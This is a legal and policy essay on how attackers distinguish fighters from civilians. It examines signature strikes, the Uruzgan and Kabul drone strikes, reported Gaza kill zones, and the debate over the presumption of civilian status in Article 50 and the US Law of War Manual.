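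Consorting with militants fails as a marker for a similar reason. A man may meet an insurgent because he supports the cause, because they are cousins, or because the insurgent runs the local court, and none of these makes him a fighter. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, seems to have had such people in mind when an interviewer asked him who could be hit. According to Common Dreams (2013), he said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", and that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting". Choo (2025) argues that the "suspected gathering" criterion has widened the principle of distinction "to an indefensible point".

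A weapon is useful evidence that someone is a fighter only if fighters are much more likely than civilians to carry it. Heller pointed out in his lecture that nearly all men in Yemen are armed. The signature of armed men in trucks therefore does little to distinguish fighters from civilians there. The men could be al-Qaeda fighters, but they could also be tribesmen on their way to a wedding, or to a battle against al-Qaeda. A rocket launcher might be useful evidence in a place where a rifle is not.

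Heller does accept that armed men travelling *towards a conflict* can be lawful targets if the attacker has evidence of a specific hostile purpose. The attacker then doesn't have to wait for them to arrive and start shooting. The two signatures may look exactly alike on video, but they differ in what else the attacker knows about where the men are going and why.

The article describes these signatures as legally inadequate, whereas Heller said in a lecture, according to the UCLA International Institute's summary, that they "blatantly violate the evidentiary requirement". The article's explanation is more convincing. If the problem were only weak evidence, a sharper camera might solve it. But even perfect proof that someone is a 25-year-old man in a dangerous valley would not show that he is a fighter.

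### The case for signature strikes

Defenders of signature strikes argue, and Heller accepts, that the principle of distinction does not require attackers to know who the target is. The humanitarian lawyer Jelena Pejic made this point in a passage that Connolly quotes, adding that attackers in real wars could seldom meet such a requirement. The law instead requires sufficient evidence of the person's conduct or combat role. On this view, even the phrase "signature strike" is misleading, because it suggests that strikes on unnamed people are a separate legal category.

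In *Drone Strikes*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves (2013) defends US policy by arguing that a state may lawfully use lethal force against an enemy belligerent during an armed conflict. This is true, but applying it to an unidentified person means assuming that the person is a belligerent, which is what a signature is supposed to establish.

The defence also rests on a factual claim, that analysts always combined a man's sex and location with other intelligence. The CIA reportedly used drone surveillance and other sources to check that its targets were militants. Some evidence also suggests that the method identified real militants. A former military official said the CIA had killed most of its "list people" without knowing they were there. In 2011 a US official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes.

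However, these figures leave out everyone else who died. Reuters reported in 2010 that only 8% of the roughly 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008, or about 40 people, were senior or mid-level. The other 460 or so may have been ordinary fighters, whom the United States could also lawfully attack, but the success stories are not evidence that they were. An air force that bombs enough gatherings of men in insurgent territory will sometimes kill a wanted man, whether or not its signatures reliably identify fighters.

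A Bush administration official said that in 2008 the government "got down to a sort of 'reasonable man' standard", according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He explained, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." The think tank also cites the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account of how Obama first learned about signature strikes. In that account, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see many military-age males associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were.

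These remarks don't prove what the written criteria were. Munter was a diplomat, and his answer sounds more like a complaint than a description of a rule. The CIA official mentioned terrorist activity as well as sex and age, although "associated with" could mean anything from planting a bomb to attending a funeral.

Heller doubted that the other intelligence was usually available. He argued that to confirm someone belongs to an armed group, analysts must follow that person over time and use intercepted communications and informants. Signature strikes mostly killed low- and mid-level militants, and a government is less likely to spend such resources on them. Many of the strikes also took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the United States was unlikely to have good sources. The legal scholar Gary Solis, whom Connolly also quotes, goes further, arguing that "the basic requirement of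 distinction cannot be satisfied" if the attacker has no independent confirmation from intercepts or informants and no way to check the results on the ground.

Defenders are right that an attacker need not know a target's name. They may also have been right in many cases about the quality of the intelligence, but they have asked the public to accept this without seeing any of it. Heller had not seen it either, so he inferred his doubts from what intelligence agencies can usually do. Official inquiries later examined how two mistaken strikes in Afghanistan happened, so more is known about them. Neither was part of the CIA's campaign in Pakistan, but in both, US forces attacked people they did not know because of how they interpreted those people's behaviour.

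### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010 a Predator drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada spotted three vehicles on a main road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles were about seven miles from a team of US special forces and Afghan soldiers who were tracking insurgents, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The crew reported on the vehicles to the forces in Afghanistan. The ground commander took the vehicles for an attacking force and ordered a strike, and US helicopters fired missiles at them. The vehicles were carrying about 30 civilians. Estimates of the dead range from 16 to 23.

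*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) examines how the strike came to seem lawful, using the investigation files and transcripts of the crew's conversations. To justify the strike, the personnel needed weapons and military-aged males in the vehicles, and movement they could describe as "tactical manoeuvring". They found all three, though nobody in the convoy was attacking anyone.

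**Weapons.** In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a crew member viewing the passengers through an infrared camera remarks that it is "weird how they all have a cold spot on their chest". The pilot replies that people there have lately been wrapping things in their clothes "so you can't PID it", meaning that a crew cannot positively identify a weapon. The pilot took the crew's inability to see weapons as a sign that the passengers were hiding them. On that reasoning, nothing the camera showed could have cleared the passengers, because they would have been suspected whether or not a rifle was visible.

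The crew had been calling the people on the trucks "individuals", "passengers" and "guys", but then began to call them "MAMs", or military-aged males. The change wasn't based on any new observation, but unlike "passengers", the new term matched something the strike required. It also made less allowance for anyone else who might be on board. Stars and Stripes reported that observers saw two children among the vehicles before the strike. Holder writes that the personnel treated the possible presence of women and children as something to manage and dismiss.

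The last requirement was manoeuvre. The special forces were on an operation nearby, so a convoy on the road could look like a Taliban force trying to outflank them. This reading depended on the first two requirements, because three vehicles on a main road are just traffic unless the passengers are armed men rather than families.

The pattern the crew believed they saw might well have passed Heller's legal test, because armed men on their way to attack a patrol are lawful targets, but the evidence did not establish that pattern. The label "military-aged male" could do so much harm here because it was only one item on the list. Nobody had to claim that being a man justified the strike, yet the label made the other two guesses easier to believe.

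Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, put much of the blame on the crew. He said they had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. He also faulted the command posts for their analysis. Officers received letters of reprimand, which usually end a career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

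Holder thinks the problem went beyond a few people's mistakes. He argues that the personnel had already decided that a strike was desirable, so they treated the legal requirements as a checklist and never seriously asked whether the passengers might not be insurgents. He does not accuse them of knowing that the passengers were civilians.

Holder studied only one case and concedes that he cannot say how common this is. But he found that the investigators treated most of this behaviour as normal practice, which is hard to explain if the only problem was an unprofessional crew. The two accounts are compatible, because a careless crew will do more harm if its procedures reward it for finding weapons and men of fighting age but not for finding reasons to doubt.

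### Kabul, August 2021

The second strike came on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie said at a briefing that in the 36 hours before the strike, US forces received more than 60 intelligence reports of further threats from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in the reports.

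At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K. US forces, who had as many as six drones over the compound that morning, followed the car for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked as an electrical engineer for a US aid group. At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit his car in the courtyard of his home, killing three men and seven children.

*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 pages of a military investigation that the New York Times obtained by suing Central Command. Those pages, along with later official statements and press reports, let readers compare what analysts saw with how they interpreted it.

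| What analysts saw | What they took it for | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a suspect compound | The car in the intelligence reports | An aid worker in an extremely common car |
| A computer bag | A bag like the one the airport bomber had used | His boss's laptop |
| Stops all over the city | A route to avoid surveillance | Errands, and lifts for colleagues |
| Men loading containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for his family |
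| A man in the courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

The first mistake was decisive. The tip about the car had some value, because the next day attackers did fire rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the suspect compound. But the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out, and it often features in threat reports in Kabul. A match with the description therefore proved very little about this car, and the case depended heavily on the compound.

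Once analysts had settled on Ahmadi, they interpreted everything else in light of their suspicion. They inferred that a package contained explosives from its size and its "careful handling", which are equally consistent with a laptop. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who ran the Pentagon's later inquiry. After an observer decides that a person is suspicious, he said, "every activity they take thereafter you start seeing it through that lens."

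At 11:19 a.m. the men unloaded bags and jugs from the car. By unlucky coincidence, a sensitive source indicated at about the same time that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies, so the unloading understandably looked like confirmation.

Other observations might have counted against the theory. The car stopped at a checkpoint run by the Taliban, who were fighting ISIS-K. It also spent time at the office of Ahmadi's employer, but the strike team apparently did not know what the building was.

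The Kabul strike directly tests the claim that many strands of intelligence make signatures reliable. The strike team had more than 60 reports from intercepts and human sources, as well as eight hours of video. But the reports described a threat to the airport, and they were connected to Ahmadi mainly by a common model of car and a stop at one address. Separate strands are useful only if they concern the same person. Ten more reports about a white Corolla would have strengthened the evidence that an attack was coming without making it any more likely that this Corolla was the right one.

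Time pressure explains part of the failure. McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but also that his forces lacked the time to develop a pattern of life. He expected to have more time for future strikes in Afghanistan. Yet one person told investigators that new intelligence received before the strike had indicated that the airport attack was delayed until the next day. The team went ahead partly because it feared losing the car.

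Driving a bomb to an airport is direct participation in hostilities, so the pattern passed Heller's legal test, as the one in Uruzgan might have, but the evidence for it was wrong. Said's team interviewed 29 people, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concludes that those involved genuinely believed they faced an imminent threat. It attributes the strike to "execution errors", confirmation bias and poor communication, and finds no violation of the law of war. The strike team acted on "reasonable certainty", and whether that was certain enough is a separate legal question.

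The finding is harder to accept for the man in the courtyard. One official told investigators that he had thought the people there were probably part of the plot, largely because someone had shut the gate behind the car and someone was running in the yard. Shutting a gate is presumably normal in Kabul. Apart from such details, the team treated the man as a fighter because he was with Ahmadi, which is close to the "consorting" signature that Heller says can never be enough. Because they treated him as a fighter, nobody counted him as a civilian when they judged the likely harm.

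Sex and age seem to have mattered less here than in Uruzgan. McKenzie's timeline describes the passengers as "adult males", but neither he nor Said cited this as a reason for suspicion. The analysts relied mostly on behaviour, which misled them just as badly, even though it sounds like the responsible alternative to a demographic proxy.

Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to argue against the emerging conclusion. This would have been sensible in both strikes, though a critic who sees the same video and does not recognise an aid group's office may not catch the mistake. The team also needed information from others. A CIA drone's video showed children shortly before the missile hit, but the warning did not reach the team in time.

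Said cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from what he considered a very unusual strike. The Intercept (2021) nevertheless generalised, writing that the evidence behind fatal strikes is "often razor thin". One error cannot show how often errors happen, but the public learned the truth about this one largely because reporters could reach the house, interview the family and collect security-camera footage. Just Security notes that strikes in remote parts of Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia have rarely had that kind of scrutiny, so the list of known mistakes is probably incomplete.

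### Entering a zone in Gaza

The analysts in Uruzgan and Kabul believed they had seen hostile behaviour, but soldiers in Gaza have described orders under which being in a certain place was enough to make someone a target. *Israel Created ‘Kill Zones’ in Gaza* (Haaretz, 2024) cites defence officials and soldiers who said that many of the 9,000 "terrorists" the army then claimed to have killed were civilians who had crossed an invisible line. The line marked an area around a position held by Israeli troops, often an abandoned house.

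A reserve officer told the newspaper that commanders define such zones in every combat area. When anyone enters one, "mainly adult males, orders are to shoot and kill," he said in the translation published by L'Orient Today, adding that this applied even to an unarmed person. His words could mean that the orders were mainly about men, in which case sex and age were part of the signature. They could also mean that most of the people who entered the zones were men, in which case the signature was location alone.

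The Palestine Chronicle's *Israeli Military Created ‘Kill Zones’ in Gaza* reports a commander's account of why civilians were in these zones. Some had returned to their houses, or had never left, to protect their property from looters. Others may have gone looking for food in places they thought the army had left. The commander said that soldiers shot such people because they perceived them as a possible threat.

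The Israeli military told Haaretz that it "has not defined 'kill zones'". A spokesperson added that troops had arrested many terrorists and suspected terrorists without harming them, even in areas of intense combat. Echols reports in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft that, officially, the provisions apply only to a person approaching Israeli forces. But commanders in the field understood "approaching" differently, and some told their troops to fire at anyone who moved into the zone.

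A later Haaretz investigation covered the Netzarim corridor, a strip across central Gaza that Israeli forces occupied. A senior officer in Division 252 said that the division commander had designated the area a kill zone. "Anyone who enters is shot," the officer said, according to Middle East Eye. Another veteran of the division said that the zone extended "as far as a sniper can see". According to Common Dreams, he told Haaretz that soldiers were killing civilians there "who are then counted as terrorists", and that announcements of casualty figures had turned the killing into a competition between units.

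These witnesses are mostly anonymous, and no written order has become public. Still, they include officers and ordinary soldiers, and they gave similar accounts in two separate investigations. The military's denial that its headquarters defined kill zones could also be true even if commanders created them locally. The reports are good evidence that some units fired on people because of where they were, but they cannot show how many units did so or how many people died as a result.

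The strongest argument for such a rule is self-defence. Hamas fighters often wear civilian clothes, and a soldier in an isolated house may have only seconds to react to someone walking towards it. If that person ignores a warning and keeps coming, his approach is some evidence of hostile intent, but only if he knows he has been warned. Crossing a line that nobody has marked or announced reveals nothing about his intentions, because he does not know it is there.

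Marking the line would make the inference a little stronger, since fewer people would cross it by accident, but it would not change anyone's legal status. A civilian does not join an armed group or take part in the fighting by ignoring an order to stay out, and he may have gone in to look for food.

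## How sure must an attacker be that a person is not a civilian?

The strike team in Kabul acted on "reasonable certainty" that Zemari Ahmadi was carrying a bomb when it killed him and nine other people. A mistaken attack can still be lawful, because the law judges attackers on what they knew and could feasibly have found out. The law therefore needs a rule about how much doubt an attacker may have and still fire. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I has one sentence on doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and lawyers disagree about how much it demands.

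### One sentence about doubt

Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider people civilians when their status is in doubt. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for houses, schools and other buildings normally used for civilian purposes, but it uses the word "presumed" instead of "considered".

The negotiators chose the two verbs deliberately, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US military academy at West Point, explain in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) on the academy's law-of-war blog, Articles of War. Several delegations wanted a rule that soldiers could easily understand. The conference also wanted to avoid confusion with another article, under which certain captured fighters are presumed to be prisoners of war until a tribunal decides. Nasu and Watts conclude that the rule on people was meant to be less legalistic than a presumption. They cite the jurist Frits Kalshoven,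 who said its aim was to end the habit of "shooting first and asking questions later".

Their history is useful, but the choice between "consider" and "presume" matters less than they suggest. A soldier who must either consider or presume a stranger to be a civilian may not attack him. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty says that soldiers should not attack people of doubtful status until more information is available.

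Nasu and Watts make a stronger point when they note that the rule applies only if there is doubt. Troops under fire from a building have little doubt about its use. But a careless attacker may have no doubts either. The attack on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 may be an example. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, treats it as an intelligence failure. The US military initially assessed that its own forces were probably responsible. Kumar (2026) reports in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a preliminary investigation found that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The school building had once belonged to a naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2016.

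An officer who trusted the old file would have had no doubt about the target. The duty to take precautions would still have applied to him, because it requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, even if he feels sure.

### How much doubt is too much?

Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, writes that no authority or scholar currently claims that any doubt whatsoever rules out an attack. Read literally, Article 50 does set that rule, but this reading comes up mostly when critics argue against it. An army fighting people without uniforms could attack almost nobody under the literal reading. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer who wrote two posts for the Articles of War series, says that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations".

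When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. France's 2001 declaration is similar on troop safety and the military situation but omits the word "substantial". Under Norway's military manual, which Nasu and Watts cite, an attacker weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

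These qualifications make most sense for a soldier at a checkpoint who has seconds to decide whether an approaching driver is a suicide bomber. They make less sense for a drone crew thousands of miles away, which is in no danger and can often keep watching. But the crew may be protecting soldiers near the target, as the crew in Uruzgan believed it was.

A still weaker reading makes the rule only a default for when information is missing. An attacker who knows nothing about a person must treat him as a civilian, but one who has real information about him must judge it in the ordinary way. The result then depends on what counts as information. A rifle pointed at a patrol clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a man's age or the valley he lives in should count at all.

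The three readings can give different answers about the same person. Suppose a man digs beside a road at night in an area where insurgents often plant bombs. If any doubt protects him, nobody may attack him, since he could be repairing a ditch. Under the British test, the commander must check what he can and then ask whether that possibility still leaves substantial doubt. If the rule is only a default, it no longer applies once there is evidence such as the digging, and the commander must decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies an attack.

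### Does the rule bind states outside the treaty?

Nasu and Watts count 177 states that have ratified the treaty. The United States and Israel have not, so the doubt rule binds them only if it is also customary law. A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. Both are hard to prove for targeting, because armies keep their decisions secret. A state that has ratified the treaty and gives people the benefit of the doubt may also just be following the treaty.

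For these reasons Nasu and Watts call the rule's customary status "unsettled". They note that the ICRC's own study of customary law does not list it as a rule, although the ICRC is sympathetic to it in the commentary. According to the commentary, when a person's status is in doubt, an attacker must carefully assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and may not automatically attack anyone who looks dubious.

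The evidence on the other side is broad. Arthur van Coller, a South African law professor who surveyed national military manuals for Articles of War, found some version of the rule in those of Russia, Ukraine, Canada, Colombia, South Africa and many other states. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried crimes from a civil war, also said that a person should be presumed a civilian if there was any doubt, even though the treaty rules for such wars do not include the presumption. According to van Coller, the legal scholar Adil Haque thinks the rule may not have been customary in the past but that states now widely accept it.

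US practice is mixed. Voss explains that in 1999 the United States ratified a treaty on mines and booby traps that contains the presumption of civilian status for houses, schools and similar buildings. Ratification shows that the United States could accept such a rule for some weapons and some objects, but it is little evidence of its position on people. The Pentagon's legal manual, as first published in 2015, rejected the presumption in general.

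### Why the Pentagon changed its manual

The 2016 edition of the manual kept this position, stating that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" and that no rule stopped commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. The department feared that a presumption would demand more certainty than is possible in war, and that fighters would exploit it by hiding among civilians, putting more civilians at risk.

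W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and Pentagon lawyer who helped draft the manual, had already made such objections, arguing that the treaty's presumption put the burden "entirely onto a force engaged in offensive operations". The burden does fall mainly on the attacker, but the attacker chooses whether to fire, and a farmer under surveillance usually has no chance to prove who he is.

Critics outside the department called the 2016 passage a mistake of law. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department’s Law of War Manual* attributed it to "fundamental legal errors, including improper citation of sources". Michael Schmitt, a scholar of targeting law, raised concerns about the same passage in 2016 with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman. In February 2023 two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Dick Durbin, asked the department to recognise the presumption clearly.

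The department did so that July. Under the manual, commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual calls this the "starting point" for a good-faith judgement. For example, if no information indicates that a person belongs to an armed force, commanders must presume he is a civilian. According to a footnote, the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat.

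The revision also adds a section on verifying targets. Feasible precautions include observing a target for longer and reviewing old target approvals at reasonable intervals, which would have been useful in Minab. If there is no time for such checks, commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

Voss doubts that the revision changed the amount of evidence an attacker needs. The 2016 text already prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", so commanders needed some evidence then and still do. But they used to start by presuming nothing about a person's status, and now they must presume that the person is protected. Voss thinks this may affect how commanders think about doubt, though that is a prediction about psychology. The presumption might have helped in Uruzgan, where the crew took even the absence of visible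 weapons as a sign of hidden ones.

### The argument at West Point

Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, opened the West Point series by welcoming the change. He thought it corrected a misstatement of international law and reflected what US forces already did. Schmitt agreed that the new text fits both custom and practice. He thinks attackers must positively conclude that a target is a military objective, though some remaining uncertainty does not permanently rule out an attack. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, said the revision would also help commanders make timely decisions.

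Cox disputed the claim about practice in his second post. He found no mention of a presumption of civilian status in the 2013 edition of the main US joint targeting publication, and Army legal handbooks published from 2016 onwards explicitly rejected it. The Army and Marine Corps field manual did tell troops to consider people civilians in cases of doubt, but it described this as a policy "more restrictive" than the law required. The manual therefore supports Meier's account of what soldiers were told, but also Cox's view that the instruction came from policy rather than law.

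Nasu and Watts argued that the word "presumption" was a misnomer and that the Pentagon had made matters worse by going beyond the treaty. Article 50 applies only in cases of doubt, whereas the manual appears to require a presumption of protection from the start. They worried that this would make troops hesitate, and asked whether a soldier could still aim a weapon or use a laser to measure the distance to a target. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a post on a Duke University site, went further and argued that the change could endanger both civilians and troops.

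Some of these fears seem exaggerated. The manual requires commanders to presume that people are protected from being "made the object of attack", and aiming or measuring a distance is not yet an attack. The presumption also does not oblige a soldier to ignore someone who is shooting at him, because the shooting is very clear evidence that the person may be attacked. Hesitation in ambiguous cases is a more serious worry, but a rule that requires soldiers to check before they shoot will inevitably cause some.

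The military lawyers' complaint about certainty is harder to answer. Geoff Corn, a law professor and former Army lawyer, argued that commanders who must presume that someone is a civilian are entitled to know what is enough to rebut the presumption. Cox agreed. He said it would be unthinkable to advise a commander to attack with no information, but he also didn't want to tell a commander to apply a presumption without explaining how to overcome it. He reported that all the military practitioners he had spoken to disliked the change, though this was not a survey.

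Cox also argued that a presumption was unnecessary for complying with distinction, because the war crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires an attacker to know that the target is a civilian. But the standard for convicting someone of a war crime need not be the standard for deciding whether to fire, and Cox himself accepted that an attack in breach of the presumption might be a lesser violation. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also set a lower bar for the crime. Kumar notes that in 2003 it held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully".

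He also argued that the manual's example merely restates the definition of a civilian, because a person is by definition a civilian if no information indicates that they are a combatant. This confuses a person's status with what an attacker knows about it. An insurgent who has never appeared in an intelligence file is still an insurgent. The presumption gives a commander a rule for how to act when he doesn't know a person's status, which the definition alone cannot provide.

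Van Coller thought that both sides gave too much weight to the legal vocabulary, and would have told soldiers to treat a person whose status is in doubt "as" a civilian while they try to find out more. This wording would be easier to use in training, but it would not answer Corn's question. Another contributor, whom van Coller identifies as Professor Lawless, observed that the presumption works by reflex in easy cases but is "relatively brittle" in hard ones. That seems right, because the rule is clearest about a person on whom there is no information, and few commanders would propose attacking such a person.

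### Did the text survive to late 2026?

The 2023 wording was probably still in force, although the evidence is indirect. In April 2026 Kumar cited it as the Department of Defense's current guidance. On 28 November 2026, none of the latest dozen headlines in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* collection mentioned a new revision. By then the department had placed its announcement of the 2023 update in a "historical collection" on its website, with a notice that the contents may be outdated. The notice concerns the web page and does not show that the department had changed the manual.

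The organisation supporting the rule changed much more. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the department's civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, though it might be partly restored. A presumption can be binding without such a programme, but commanders with fewer people to question a target file will probably find fewer reasons for doubt.

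### What would a reasonable attacker believe?

In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges held that an attacker may not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and the information he has, that the person is a combatant. To secure a conviction, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

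The test is objective, so an honest but unreasonable belief is no defence. It also takes account of the attacker's circumstances: a sniper with a clear view and plenty of time has less excuse for a mistake than a soldier who glimpses someone through smoke. The test is more forgiving at a criminal trial than the doubt rule is on the battlefield, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. Doubt that should have protected a possible civilian during the attack can then benefit the accused, so an acquittal does not prove that the attack followed the rule.

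In its targeted killings judgment of December 2006, the Israeli Supreme Court reviewed Israel's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. It held that the army needed well-founded and thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities before treating him as a civilian who had lost his protection from attack. The court placed a heavy burden of proof on the army and required careful verification in cases of doubt. It also required an independent investigation after an attack.

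The judgment did not express the burden as a percentage. Because it focused on activities, knowing exactly who a man was would not be enough if the army did not know what he had done. The judges were considering planned attacks on particular suspects, so they could reasonably expect more verification than a court would expect of a soldier under fire.

The US manual's standard is roughly similar to the Galić test, but less clearly worded. It requires an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, which sounds purely subjective. It then says that commanders must exercise professional judgement and that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Voss reads the two passages together as requiring a belief that is both honest and reasonable. She acknowledges that Corn sees other possible readings, including one that requires only honesty. According to van Coller,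 William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, wanted the manual to refer to "reasonably" available information. Without that word, a commander might claim good faith after ignoring a source he could easily have checked.

### "Near certainty" and "reasonable certainty"

Commanders can also set stricter standards than the law requires, and the United States has used two well-known ones. The White House's 2013 rules required "near certainty". The standard in the Kabul strike was "reasonable certainty", which is less demanding. The instruction card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification, which the Uruzgan crew called "PID", as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one.

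Neither phrase has an official number. A high standard of certainty also cannot make up for a loose definition of a fighter. An analyst who assumes that every man beside a militant is a fighter can honestly report near certainty that an attack will harm no non-combatants, but only because he has already counted those men as fighters.

In 2021, officials told the New York Times that the first Trump administration's rules for some countries had kept the requirement of near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but had required only reasonable certainty for civilian men. If their account is accurate, those rules did not make a man a lawful target because of his sex and age, but they let an attacker be less sure that he would not be harmed. Article 50 gives no basis for this difference, since it protects anyone whose status is in doubt, regardless of sex or age.

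### Would a number help?

One way to answer Corn would be to set a minimum probability. An attacker could fire only if he thought the person was more likely than not to be a fighter, for example, or only if he thought it at least 90% likely. Such a rule would be easy to state, and it would make clear how many errors it tolerates. If an attacker's estimates were accurate and every target were exactly 90% likely to be a fighter, one in ten of the people he attacked would be civilians.

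In a 2012 law review article, Corn himself looked for a more flexible standard in US search-and-seizure law, which requires police to have stronger grounds for an arrest than for a brief stop. The comparison is attractive because officers already apply these standards without calculating percentages. But police can release someone they have stopped by mistake, whereas an air force cannot undo a strike.

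Another approach ties the threshold to the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, and suppose that killing a civilian by mistake is *k* times as bad as letting a fighter go. The expected cost of holding fire is then *p*, and the expected cost of attacking is *k*(1 − *p*). Attacking has the lower expected cost only if

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 90%.

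The Pentagon's manual lists similar considerations without weighing them. According to Voss, a commander deciding how much certainty he needs may consider the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if he is wrong, the risk to his own forces, and the military advantage. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation also takes account of the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause. It says attackers need not meet the standard of a criminal trial, but must reach whatever certainty they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

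Balancing these harms without a minimum threshold could let a commander attack someone who is probably a civilian because the man he hopes to kill is important. If he thinks that letting a particular insurgent escape would be four times as bad as killing a civilian, *k* is one quarter and the threshold falls to 20%. The Galić test would not allow such an attack, since nobody can reasonably believe that a person is a fighter while thinking he is probably not one. A workable rule would therefore need a minimum level of belief that military advantage could not lower, though the stakes could still require more certainty.

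Voss objects that in practice nobody can attach numerical values to these factors, and that commanders rely on intuition and experience. Van Coller also thinks a fixed, quantifiable threshold is unrealistic when intelligence is limited and unreliable. A commander who says he is 90% sure may have no better basis for it than one who says he is fairly sure, and the percentage may make a guess seem more precise than it is.

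These are good reasons not to demand a calculation from a soldier under fire. They are less convincing for planned attacks, where analysts have hours or weeks and can later compare their confidence with the results. Each decision to fire also implies a threshold, because it accepts some risk of killing a civilian, and leaving that threshold unstated makes it easier for the risk to vary between commanders. Software that flags people as possible fighters makes it harder to avoid choosing a threshold, because somebody has to decide what score is high enough.

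### A man about whom almost nothing is known

Suppose a drone crew sees a man who looks about 30 walking through a district where insurgents operate. The crew knows nothing else about him.

| Test | When it forbids an attack | What it means for this man |
|---|---|---|
| Any doubt | Whenever the attacker has any doubt | He is protected |
| Substantial doubt | When serious doubt remains after the attacker has checked | He is protected, because most men in such a district may be civilians |
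| Default only | When no information points to a fighter | He is protected unless his sex, age and location count as such information |
| 2016 US manual | When the case against him is merely speculative | He is probably protected, though no presumption helps him |
| Galić | When no reasonable person could believe he is a combatant | He is protected |
| Israeli Supreme Court | When the army lacks verified information about his identity and activities | He is protected, because his activities are unknown |

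None of the tests clearly permits an attack, but a different location could change that. If the man is in a trench from which insurgents are firing, or deep inside a closed military camp, his position is strong evidence of what he is doing there. Most of that evidence comes from the place, so it would be much the same for a woman.

The default reading and the 2023 manual share a weakness. Commanders must presume protection "unless" the available information indicates otherwise, but the presumption does not specify how strong that indication must be. A determined analyst could argue that being a man of 30 in that district is a small indication that someone is not protected, and that this is enough to end the presumption. The requirement of good faith should rule this out, at least if Voss is right that the belief must also be reasonable. It would be safer to state plainly that such facts do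 not rebut the presumption by themselves, but the manual's example deals only with a person about whom there is no information.

The manual is also less clear about bystanders. Suppose the same man is standing next to an identified commander whom the crew intends to attack. The man is not the object of the attack, so the main sentence of the 2023 presumption does not obviously cover him. Article 50 protects him better because it determines who must be considered a civilian, including when the attacker weighs expected civilian harm under the rule of proportionality. The manual's example, in which commanders must presume that an unknown person "is a civilian", supports the same result.

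## May sex and age count as evidence at all?

The doubt rule protects a man if an attacker knows only his sex, age and location. Usually the attacker knows more, for example that the man is digging beside a road or riding with a known insurgent, and must decide whether his sex and age add anything to that. Sex and age might be enough by themselves to make him a target, they might be one factor among several, or the attacker might have to ignore them.

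Almost nobody argues that sex and age are legally enough to establish combatant status. The White House disowned that view in 2013, and even the official who partly confirmed the Times report to ProPublica also relied on intelligence about bomb-making.

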